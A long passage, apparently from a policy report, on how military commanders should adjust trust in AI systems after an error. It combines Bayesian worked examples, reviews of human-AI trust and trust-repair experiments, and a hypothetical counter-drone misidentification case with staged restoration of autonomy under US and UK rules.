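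chance of a fault = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 69 per cent

The chance that the next decision will be wrong rises from about 3 per cent to 14 per cent. The 200 earlier successes do little to prevent this, because the jet achieved them somewhere else.

Each correct decision in the valley then multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. After 15 correct decisions, the chance of a fault is back to 10 per cent or below. The figures change if the possible fault makes only 5 per cent of decisions wrong.

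| Decisions the fault makes wrong | Chance of a fault before the error | Chance after one error | Correct decisions needed to return to 10% or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 69% | 15 |
| 5% | 10% | 36% | 40 |

The milder fault, which makes a jet wrong one time in 20, is less alarming at first but harder to rule out, because the jet will often make many decisions in a row without another error.

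The starting figure of 10 per cent is the commander's judgement, and it affects the result. With the more serious fault, a commander who started at 2 per cent would reach 29 per cent after the error, and one who started at 30 per cent would reach 90 per cent. A recent software update or a move to unfamiliar ground is a reason to start higher. Correct decisions restore confidence only if the system made them in the valley and someone has checked them.

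### Why the cause matters more than the count

In both calculations, the commander has seen one error. The chance of another on the next decision is about 1 per cent if the error rate is fixed, but 14 per cent if the software may have a fault in the valley. Finding the cause can therefore change the commander's confidence more than dozens of further decisions would. If investigators discover that the software identified the truck correctly and the operator misread the screen, the software's decision counts as correct, and the chance of a fault falls from 69 per cent to about 8 per cent.

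If the software turns out to mistake almost any raised crane for a launch rail, the commander should expect it to be wrong about nearly every crane but can trust its other decisions about as much as before.

In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) take this case-by-case reasoning furthest. They propose a program that judges each opinion in its circumstances rather than giving an overall rating to the person or AI that offered it. When they applied it to data from three earlier studies of people deciding with AI assistance, it increased rewards by 10 to 38 per cent. They have not yet tested whether people would follow the program's advice while making decisions.

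The valley calculation also shows that giving a failure more weight than a success can be rational. One error multiplies the odds of a serious fault by 20, and it takes about 14 correct decisions to cancel that. Sound systems rarely err, so an error is strong evidence of a fault. A correct decision is only weak evidence of soundness, because faulty systems are usually right too.

### People who saw a better forecaster err

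Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it performs better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the standard evidence, from five experiments with students and online workers. In the first, 361 people played the role of an admissions officer and forecast the class percentile ranks of past business students. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

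The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which paid a dollar for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the true result.

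The model was more accurate than the participants in all five experiments. People's average error was 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's when they forecast students' results, and 90 to 97 per cent larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it in all four experiments that tested this. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 83 per cent of them saw the model do better. In three of the four comparisons, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

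In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its forecasts and 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts barely changed when they saw their own mistakes. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model and another person. Seeing the model err still made them less willing to choose it, though they seemed readier to choose it over a stranger than over themselves. A commander choosing between the captain and the jet is in a similar position. The captain would be more like the participants in the first experiment if someone asked her whether the jet should take over her missions.

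Losing some confidence in the model made people's expectations more accurate. In the largest experiment, which had 1,036 participants, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. The true figure was 6. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was closer but still far too high. Their mistake was to reject a model they expected to do better than they would. Among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 63 per cent chose it if they had not seen its forecasts and 55 per cent if they had.

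The experiments also only loosely resemble a single bad call after a long run of success. The model that made forecasts about students was off by about 23 percentiles on average, so participants saw one imperfect forecast after another. They had no earlier record to weigh against the errors, only a description of the model as sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts.

Participants may have forgiven people more readily because they thought people improve. They rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. In the first experiment, people did not improve, and their average error was about 27 percentiles both in practice and afterwards. The belief is more reasonable for the captain, who will probably remember the recovery truck for the rest of her career, while the jet will make the same mistake until engineers change its software.

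Later work has found limits to the effect. According to *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, it disappears when people learn that the AI's previous error was small enough, or the human's large enough. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. An officer who can adjust a program's recommendations may therefore return to the program sooner after an error, whether or not the adjustments make the recommendations more accurate.

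### Beliefs that move too slowly

A more recent experiment found that people's beliefs about an AI change too little, whereas algorithm aversion suggests that people react too strongly to errors. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use a simulated AI for three tasks. The researchers fixed its accuracy in advance at 30 per cent for checking grammar, 60 per cent for planning a day's travel and 90 per cent for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

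Before each task, participants also stated what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. From this the researchers worked out how firmly each person held their opening belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier observations, n₀. Bayes' rule then gives

change in belief = (result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far. Someone who starts at 80 per cent with an n₀ of 10 should lower their estimate by about 7 points after one wrong answer. On average, participants moved about half as far as the formula required, so this person would drop by less than 4 points.

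The benchmark came from people's own predictions, so participants reacted less than they had said they would. Some of those predictions made no sense, and under the strictest rules the researchers kept only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds. Looser rules that kept up to 6,560 gave nearly the same result. The average combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so it does not show whether an error had more effect than a success. The formula also assumes a fixed error rate, so an officer who suspected that conditions had changed would have good reason to adjust their confidence by more than it requires.

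The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because people can lower their estimate of a system too little and still prefer to rely on themselves. In the airline task, Dietvorst's participants also adjusted too little, since they still expected the model to get 15 states exactly right when the true figure was 6. Biswas and colleagues found that people delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and, for any given belief about the AI, delegated less when they were confident in their own ability.

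Beliefs also carried over between tasks. When participants' estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since competence at one task can be weak evidence of competence at another. But carry-over is risky when soldiers use one chatbot for many purposes. An analyst may expect too much when she asks it about a ship's cargo because she has watched it write a hundred good memos, or ignore a useful warning because she has seen it botch a travel claim.

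### Falling at once and recovering slowly

In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated plant that pasteurised juice. Participants could control the pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and rated their trust as they went along. When a pump developed a fault, trust fell, and it took several more trials to recover.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation in which trust depended on its previous level, how well the plant was running and whether there was a fault. Because trust depends partly on its previous level, it recovers gradually. Suppose a fault cuts someone's trust from 90 to 50 out of 100, and each good trial restores a fifth of the remaining gap. After six good trials, trust is still just below 80.

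Some later models give failures and successes different weights. Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang proposed one in 2021 that closely resembles the fixed-rate calculation. They express trust as

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds to α and each failure adds to β, by amounts that vary from person to person. If α and β both start at 1 and every event adds 1, the commander's distrust of the jet, which is 1 minus trust, rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent after the error, as before. If the commander instead gives a failure ten times the weight of a success, distrust rises to 11/212, or about 5 per cent. It then takes about 2,000 correct decisions to bring distrust back to 0.5 per cent, compared with 201 for someone who weighs successes and failures equally.

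Whether this commander is being unreasonable depends on what caused the error. If errors come at a fixed rate, a weight of ten is a large overreaction. If the error may reveal a fault that appears only in this valley, it deserves extra weight, but about 15 good decisions there, rather than 2,000, should remove most of the doubt. A model with fixed weights cannot distinguish these situations, and someone who reacts the same way to every error will sometimes be too harsh and sometimes too lenient.

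A failure can also lower confidence a lot because people notice it and give little credit for successes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a term's courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant then corrected the mistake. Everyone received a valid schedule, but people trusted the adviser less after a mistake and trusted the AI no more for catching one.

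This experiment gives some reason to doubt that people readily forgive other people, because the adviser lost trust over an error that did no harm. It also suggests that software might gain little trust by catching stale target records or mistaken identifications, though one session of course planning is slim evidence about a headquarters.

### A robot that apologises

Trust repair is anything that restores trust after a failure, such as an explanation, an apology, a correction or renewed good performance. Researchers at TNO, the organisation behind the camouflage study, have tested apologies from artificial teammates in several simulated missions. *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) reports the first of these tests. Its 66 participants, mostly students, played a game in which they had to return to base while short of ammunition. A robot advised them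 when to take shelter. In one message, the robot reported no enemies, and the participant then ran into one.

Afterwards the robot admitted to every participant that its advice had been wrong. Some also heard an explanation, that it had misclassified the enemy because he was carrying an ally's weapon. Others heard "I am really sorry", and others heard both. Average trust had fallen from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error, and recovered to 4.44. The rise was clear only in the group that heard both regret and an explanation. Regret alone had a borderline effect, and an explanation alone had no significant effect.

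This evidence for apologies is weaker than it first appears. Each group had only 14 to 18 people, and those who heard an apology happened to have lost more trust beforehand. The group that heard neither regret nor an explanation ended with more trust than the group that heard both. People's stated willingness to follow the robot's next piece of advice fell by about a quarter after the error. The apology had no detectable effect on that willingness, and none of the messages restored it.

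### Civilians and soldiers in the same house

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested the same idea with 64 civilians and 65 members of the Dutch armed forces. Participants watched first-person videos of two house searches in which a small drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. On the second floor it reported no danger, but there was either a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. Half the participants then heard an apology that blamed a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and ended "I am sorry this put you in danger". The others heard nothing.

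On a scale from 1 to 6, average trust changed as follows:

| | Before the error | After the error | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Military participants | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points after an apology and by 0.34 without one. Among military participants, the apology made no statistically significant difference. Some of them told the researchers afterwards that soldiers often say "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation" but rarely say "I am sorry".

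The results leave open whether apologies work on soldiers. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, and an effect that is significant in one group of about 65 people but not in another may be much the same size in both. They also tested only one wording of the apology. The soldiers' remarks suggest that a plain admission of error might have worked better, but the researchers did not try that on the soldiers in this experiment.

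Military participants regained about half of the trust they had lost, and civilians about a third. Neither group had received new evidence that the drone was accurate, because they gave their last rating immediately after its third message, before learning whether that message was right. Kox and colleagues suggest that the uneventful moments in between may have reassured people.

In one of the two searches, the drone gave a figure for its certainty, such as "70% certainty" that the next floor was clear. Both groups trusted the drone more overall when it did this, and civilians' trust fell less after the error. This is a sensible response if the figure is accurate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a drone has a fault that makes it wrong half the time. One error raises the chance of a fault to only 16 per cent if a sound drone's reports are wrong 30 per cent of the time, but to 85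 per cent if they are wrong just 1 per cent of the time. But a manufacturer could exploit this by adding a modest certainty figure to every message, which would soften people's reaction to errors without giving them any information about the drone.

### Errors, choices and repeated failures

People may react differently when a partner endangers them on purpose rather than by mistake. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) put participants on a simulated military mission behind a human or robotic partner who led the way and warned of danger. After participants met a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, for the sake of the mission. Explaining the error restored participants' view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining the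 choice restored only their view of its ability.

This is reasonable, because a choice reveals more about what the partner will do next time. A sensor that misses one threat in 100 will probably detect the next, but a robot that ranks speed above its companion's safety will keep doing so until someone changes its settings. A commander might even want that ranking for an urgent mission, if they had approved it in advance.

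Kox and colleagues found no differences between the human and robotic partners, which counts against the idea that people always judge machines more harshly. But the human partner was also a figure on a screen, and participants had no history with either partner.

In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. After each mistake the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained the error or promised to do better, depending on the participant's group. None of these responses fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness after repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises came to have much the same effect, and denials were the least effective.

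The participants were right to be reluctant to trust the robot again. In the valley calculation, a second error immediately after the first would raise the chance of a serious fault from 69 to 98 per cent. Repeating a mistake after a promise is also evidence that the promise has no connection with what the robot does.

### Trust that rises when nothing has been fixed

Apologies and explanations can restore people's trust in a system that has not improved. In her dissertation, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) accepts that the aim should not be to maximise trust, and gives the example of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian while its backup operator was streaming a television show.

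Whether restoring trust after an error does good depends on what caused the error. Suppose an officer makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions when she identifies vehicles without software. She stops using an identification program after it makes one error, but an on-screen apology persuades her to go back to it. If the program is sound and errs 1 per cent of the time, she will make about 10 mistakes in the next 1,000 decisions, so the apology will have prevented about 40. If a fault makes the program wrong 20 per cent of the time, she will make about 200 mistakes, so the apology will have caused about 150.

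Given a 69 per cent chance of a fault, she should expect about 140 mistakes if she goes straight back to the program and follows every recommendation. She would do better to rely on her own judgement while someone checks the program's answers in the background. After ten correct answers in the same conditions, its expected error rate would fall just below her own 5 per cent.

The explanation in the house-search experiment shows how trying to repair trust can mislead. Participants were told that the drone had given wrong advice because of a faulty signal from its infrared camera, but not that the camera now worked. A careful soldier should have become more suspicious of the drone's next all-clear, since it might depend on the same camera. But civilians who heard an explanation of this kind with an apology regained more trust than those who heard nothing.

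An accurate explanation could be very useful if it changed what people relied on. A message such as "The infrared camera has failed; do not use my reports for dark rooms" would lower confidence in some of the drone's reports and preserve it in others. Researchers testing such messages would need to measure whether people then follow good advice and reject bad advice, because a higher trust score doesn't show that they do.

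### What a captain's apology tells a commander

When the captain tells her commander "I was wrong, I should have made a second pass", she shows that she knows which decision was wrong and what she should have done instead. Her admission may also count against her at her next promotion. The message in the drone experiment carried no such risk. Researchers had written it beforehand, and the drone would have played it whether or not anyone had repaired the camera.

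An apology is evidence of future improvement only if people who will improve are more likely to apologise than people who won't. Suppose the commander thinks there is an even chance that the captain will correct her habit of skipping the second pass. From experience, the commander believes that 80 per cent of pilots who go on to correct a fault admit it frankly, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't correct it. Her admission then raises the chance that she will improve from 50 to 67 per cent. If a machine apologises after every detected error, it does so whether or not it will improve, so its apology leaves a 50 per cent chance of improvement unchanged.

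A human apology can be just as empty. Some officers apologise for every mistake without changing how they work, and their commanders learn to ignore the apologies. A captain may also apologise because she expects a lighter punishment. Her commander can usually find out whether she means it by asking what she will do differently and then watching her next few missions.

For the jet, the best substitute is a test of what its engineers have changed. Suppose there is again an even chance that they have corrected how the software treats cranes, and they test it on new images of recovery trucks. A corrected version would pass 95 per cent of the time and an uncorrected one 5 per cent, so a pass raises the chance that they have corrected the fault from 50 to 95 per cent. A pass is much stronger evidence than the captain's apology, but the test covers only recovery trucks.

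## Restricting, restoring or ending reliance after an error

If the jet passes a test on new images of recovery trucks, the commander has a reason to let it fly again. The test doesn't determine where to send it, which targets to allow or how closely someone should watch it. Some of these decisions can't wait for the engineers, because the next mission may leave in an hour.

### A friendly drone in the snow

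Suppose a brigade has 12 bases, each with the same counter-drone system. A radar and a camera detect small drones, machine-learning software labels them friendly or hostile, and the system automatically fires at anything labelled hostile within two kilometres. A gunner watches and can stop it. On the first snowy morning of the winter, the system at one base labels a friendly reconnaissance drone hostile as it returns and destroys it, and the wreckage falls in an empty field.

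The base commander has five choices. She can keep using the system and accept that the error may happen again. She can add a check, such as making the gunner approve each shot. She can narrow the operating envelope so that the system no longer fires in snow. She can suspend it in all weather until engineers know more, or withdraw it for good.

She compares them using rough figures. She expects 30 attack drones in the next month, ten of them in snow, and 120 friendly flights, 40 of them in snow. The system stops nine in ten attackers. It has never hit a friendly drone in clear weather, but she fears it might hit one in ten in snow. If gunners have to approve its shots in snow, the delay lets two more attackers through but halves the number of friendly drones hit. Gunners working alone stop only half the attackers in any weather, and would hit perhaps one friendly drone a month in snow and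 one in clear weather.

| Choice | Attack drones that get through | Friendly drones shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 3 | 4 |
| Gunner approves each shot in snow | 5 | 2 |
| Gunners alone in snow | 7 | 1 |
| Gunners alone in all weather | 15 | 2 |

Suspending the system in all weather is worse on both counts than keeping it for clear days, so to justify that she would need some reason to think the fault extends beyond snow. The choice among the other options depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If reconnaissance drones are cheap and an attack drone could kill soldiers in their tents, carrying on may be best, even though it destroys more friendly drones than any other option. If helicopters use the same airspace and the software might mistake one for a hostile drone, she should stop automatic fire in snow at once.

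Until a replacement arrives, withdrawing a system has the same results as suspending it. Withdrawal makes sense when engineers can't find the fault, when a better system would cost less than the repair, or when the system keeps operating outside its authorized limits.

### The first day

Suppose helicopters do use the airspace, so she stops automatic fire in snow. She then has to define snow. Falling flakes, white ground, low sun or ice on the lens could each have caused the error. Shaya's networks could often name a vehicle from the strip of ground around it, so the ground is a plausible cause. A wide restriction covering falling snow, lying snow and any temperature below freezing is a safer start, and she can drop conditions as investigators rule them out. A tired gunner also has to be able to apply the restriction, so it should depend on something anyone can check, such as a thermometer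 reading, rather than on whether the view differs from the training data, which only an engineer could judge.

Her staff should copy the records before anyone restarts the system or installs an update. Investigators will want the camera frames, the radar track, the score the software gave, its version and settings, the weather, the gunner's screen and the day's flight schedule. They will also need a copy of the model to rerun the decision.

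The other 11 bases need a warning the same day, since identical software will probably make the same mistake there. A useful warning includes the software version, the conditions and the type of drone, and states that there has been one error and its cause is unknown. These details can easily be lost as the warning is passed on. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) uses the term "qualification attrition" for the way assumptions and doubts drop out as an analysis passes from one person or program to the next, even when each does a competent job. The paper is a theory of business decisions and has no data, but the problem is familiar from summaries of summaries. By the third headquarters, the warning may have become "system unreliable", and a base with no snow may switch off a system that works there.

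In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (2026), Major Greg Galey of the US Air Force argues that headquarters should share information widely but leave decisions to the people nearest the action. He describes how British radar stations and observers in 1940 fed one common picture of German raids, while local sector stations decided when to launch fighters and where to send them. Galey is writing about human command, not AI, but the method suits a software warning. The brigade can tell all 12 bases what happened and let each commander weigh it against the local weather and threat. If the fault could kill a helicopter crew, however, the brigade may reasonably impose the restriction on everyone.

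### Finding the fault and testing the repair

Suppose investigators test the software on 100 stored pictures of friendly drones over grass, and it gets one wrong. When they replace the grass with snow, it gets 22 wrong. They then find that nearly all the snowy pictures in its training data came from a sector where people had filmed only enemy drones, so the software had learned to treat snow as a sign of a hostile drone. They also find that ice had stopped the reconnaissance drone's identification beacon from answering the base's radio query.

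The beacon needs a heater and the software needs pictures of friendly drones over snow. If the engineers use AI to write the new code, a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, software teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, which would help the next investigators.

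The engineers have to repeat the old tests on the retrained software as well as run new ones in snow, because the repair could make the system miss attackers in July. US policy requires this kind of retesting. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons, calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, any change to a system's operating state, for instance through machine learning, requires the system to be tested again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

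The directive requires these measures to provide "sufficient confidence" but sets no figure. Scharre (2023) noted that the previous version used "ensure", a stricter standard. The new wording is more realistic, since no number of tests can ensure that a learned system will work, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. The text may also change soon, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

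### Returning authority in stages

A commander can turn "sufficient confidence" into numbers by setting a threshold for each increase in freedom before the trials begin. For the repaired system, the stages in snow might look like this:

| What the system may do in snow | Friendly flights it must label correctly, without an error, before the next stage |
|---|---|
| Label drones in the background, with gunners working unaided | 45 |
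| Show its label after the gunner has made a judgement; nobody fires without a second source | 230 |
| Fire unless the gunner stops it, only at bases with no crewed aircraft nearby | 2,995 |
| Fire as it did before the error | |

Only flights made after the repair count. By the formula for failure-free trials, the three thresholds of 45, 230 and 2,995 flights correspond to reliabilities of 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent. If all 12 bases run the same version and each flies two friendly drones on a snowy day, the brigade collects 24 flights a day. It would reach the first threshold in two snowy days and the second in ten, but the third would take 125, which is more than most winters provide. These times are optimistic because flights on the same day share the same light and snow. The brigade may have to accept that the system won't regain full authority in snow before spring, or ever.

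Software that labelled everything friendly would pass a test that used only friendly flights. Before the system fires by itself again, the brigade could also fly 40 practice attacks against it and allow no more than four misses. A pass would give just over 90 per cent confidence that the system stops at least 80 per cent of attackers. But a system that stops 90 per cent would fail this test more than a third of the time, so a commander who doesn't want to reject good systems needs more practice attacks.

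The commander also needs a rule for new errors. Suppose the system goes back a stage and restarts the count whenever it labels a friendly drone hostile. A system that is 99.9 per cent reliable would still have about a one-in-five chance of making at least one such error in 230 flights. A strict rule will therefore sometimes set back a reliable system because of bad luck, which seems acceptable where helicopters fly but excessive where only cheap drones do.

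### Helping gunners judge the system

During these stages, a gunner has to know when to believe the label. Warning gunners that the software can be wrong is easy, but letting them experience its errors seems to work better. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people supervised a simulated control system with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the program's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. Their checking was still incomplete, and across all participants, those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least.

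The US Air Force already plans to build trust through practice. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reported that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall sees simulations and exercises as the key to trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. Exercises in which the software always works would increase trust in it without making it more accurate. Planting errors in exercises can make operators trust the software too little. A gunner who sees one wrong label in five during training may reject too many correct ones at a base where one in 200 is wrong, so instructors should also give the real error rate.

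A display of uncertainty can help the gunner judge which labels to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, where a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the others also saw its current confidence. The second group had fewer stalls due to ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

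Displaying the software's confidence can also mislead. *As Confidence Aligns*, a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that this could persist after they stopped using the AI. Telling people immediately whether each decision was right reduced the effect. If the faulty software had labelled the reconnaissance drone "hostile, 97 per cent", showing that number would have made the gunner less likely to intervene. Until engineers have checked the confidence scores in snow, a low temperature reading is probably a better warning of possible error than the scores themselves.

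Requiring the gunner to make a judgement before seeing the label has mixed results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's advice. People followed bad advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when it appeared immediately with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so soldiers may be tempted to find ways around such designs.

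In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So deciding first can make people stubborn as well as careful. It also doesn't protect people who can't check their answer, since Holbrook's participants always decided first and still usually changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Deciding first didn't slow the radiologists, but a gunner has less time. A drone flying at 30 metres a second crosses the two-kilometre zone in 67 seconds, and if the gunner takes eight seconds to enter a judgement, the drone comes 240 metres closer.

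A second source is the most promising aid, provided that its failures are independent of the software's. If the software mislabels 10 per cent of friendly drones in snow and the beacon independently fails on 5 per cent of flights, both fail on 0.5 per cent of flights. But if the same cold weather raises the beacon's failure rate to 30 per cent, both fail on 3 per cent of flights, six times as often. The day's flight schedule is a second source that cold cannot disable, though it may be out of date.

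A second person looking at the same screen is a weaker check than it appears. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation missed and to follow its wrong directions. Adding a second program does not guarantee an independent check either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

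Adding a person does not necessarily improve the result either. Hill cites a 2024 synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, though results varied by task. If the repaired software becomes better than the gunners in snow, requiring them to approve every shot could cause more mistakes as well as delay firing.

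### What the base loses without the system

The strongest reason not to withdraw a system quickly is the protection it provides. In the example, suspending it in all weather lets 15 attack drones through in a month, compared with seven if the base still uses it on clear days. A commander who fears blame will tend to suspend a system too readily, because the loss of a friendly drone is visible and nobody can identify the attacks that a suspended system would have stopped.

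Checks also take time, especially when they involve a higher headquarters. Galey warns that decisions delayed by hierarchy often arrive too late to matter, and that sending more decisions up the chain of command can make a force more fragile. If a drone is 67 seconds away, calling brigade has the same effect as deciding not to fire. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reported a similar argument from Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, that trust in a system is crucial when a threat is seconds away. Hiatt wants people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right that there may be only seconds to respond.

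An enemy may also provoke errors to get a system switched off. Suppose each of the 12 bases faces one attack drone a day, and the brigade responds to an error by suspending every system for ten days. Of 120 attackers, 60 get through instead of 12. The enemy would have got 48 more drones past the defences by jamming one beacon in a snowstorm. If the brigade stops automatic fire only in snow, and it snows one day in three, 16 more get through. A commander can reduce the enemy's gain further by keeping the response secret and having trained gunners ready to take over. She still can't ignore a provoked error, because it shows a real weakness that the enemy now knows about.

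Some apparent errors turn out to be the right action. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has flown with collaborative combat aircraft describes behaviour that is unexpected but correct. The pilot wants aircrews to judge surprises on their merits rather than treat them as malfunctions, as they traditionally do, because an autonomous wingman that only does what people expect is of limited use. The counter-drone system, for example, might be right to hold fire on a drone that the gunner is sure is hostile.

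The pilot's remedy is a manual that rates risk by how hard a task is for the machine rather than for a person, states that risk as a probability, and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. The machine's difficulty matters because a person may not notice it. A gunner with a clear view can recognise a familiar drone over snow fairly easily, so nothing about the task would warn her that it is hard for the software. But a wingman's clever manoeuvre is easier to judge on its merits than a shot, because the drone or helicopter will be gone before anyone has judged the shot.

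### When it comes back too soon

The main danger of restoring reliance too soon comes from the pace of combat. During a heavy attack, a commander may turn automatic fire back on because the guns can't keep up without it, then leave it on because nothing went wrong that night. A few nights without an error provide much less evidence than 230 flights. The second Patriot accident in 2003 followed a similarly hurried return to readiness.

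Official policy adds to this pressure. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, which states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official insisted that a person always takes part in critical operational decisions.

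In a memo on counter-drone weapons signed on 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must grant interim or conditional approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, which makes approving easier than refusing. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

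Interim approvals suit a staged return well because each stage is a conditional approval. The memo's rule on safety reviews is more worrying. It bars the services from repeating a review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates a new risk. Retrained software should count as a material change. But if the original review approved the system for "base defence" without mentioning weather, an official could treat snow as part of the same use case, even after the error. The existing rules on operational use remain unchanged, and under the memo, a delivery counts as a success only if operators are trained to use the system lawfully and safely.

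A quick return to manual control also becomes riskier over time, because people lose skills they don't use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it to find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. But if gunners lose skill similarly, the base cannot count on them to stop half the attackers after a season of watching the system do it.

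This makes it more dangerous to switch the system off, and is also a reason not to return straight to full automatic fire. Gunners who never practise again will be worse at taking over after the next error. They get that practice on days when the system works only in the background. The brigade could keep one such day a week after the repair, though a few more attackers would get through.

### Who decides in practice

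The base commander can stop automatic fire by herself, and the brigade can extend the order to all 12 bases. Neither can repair the software. The supplier writes the new version, the service's programme office accepts it, and testers decide whether the evidence is adequate. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in operational conditions.

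Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a manned base against sudden or massed attacks, so the counter-drone system would need testing but probably no senior review. The deputy secretary can waive required reviews "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported, and such needs are likely to arise in a war where systems make bad calls.

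Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. The rules apply throughout a system's life, so they would still cover a retrained model. Like the American directive, JSP 936 lets those in charge of each system decide how many error-free flights are enough, though the base commander can at least ask the named officer.

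The American arrangements involve more offices and are still changing. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems. He then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the memo was issued in December. The joint task force on counter-drone weapons coordinates safety reviews of those weapons. A commander who wants her snow warning to reach every user of the software could reasonably try any of the three.

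Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the June memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. This fits mission command, but it also means that the officer who restores a system may be the one who needs it most urgently.

### Three people in an office of ten

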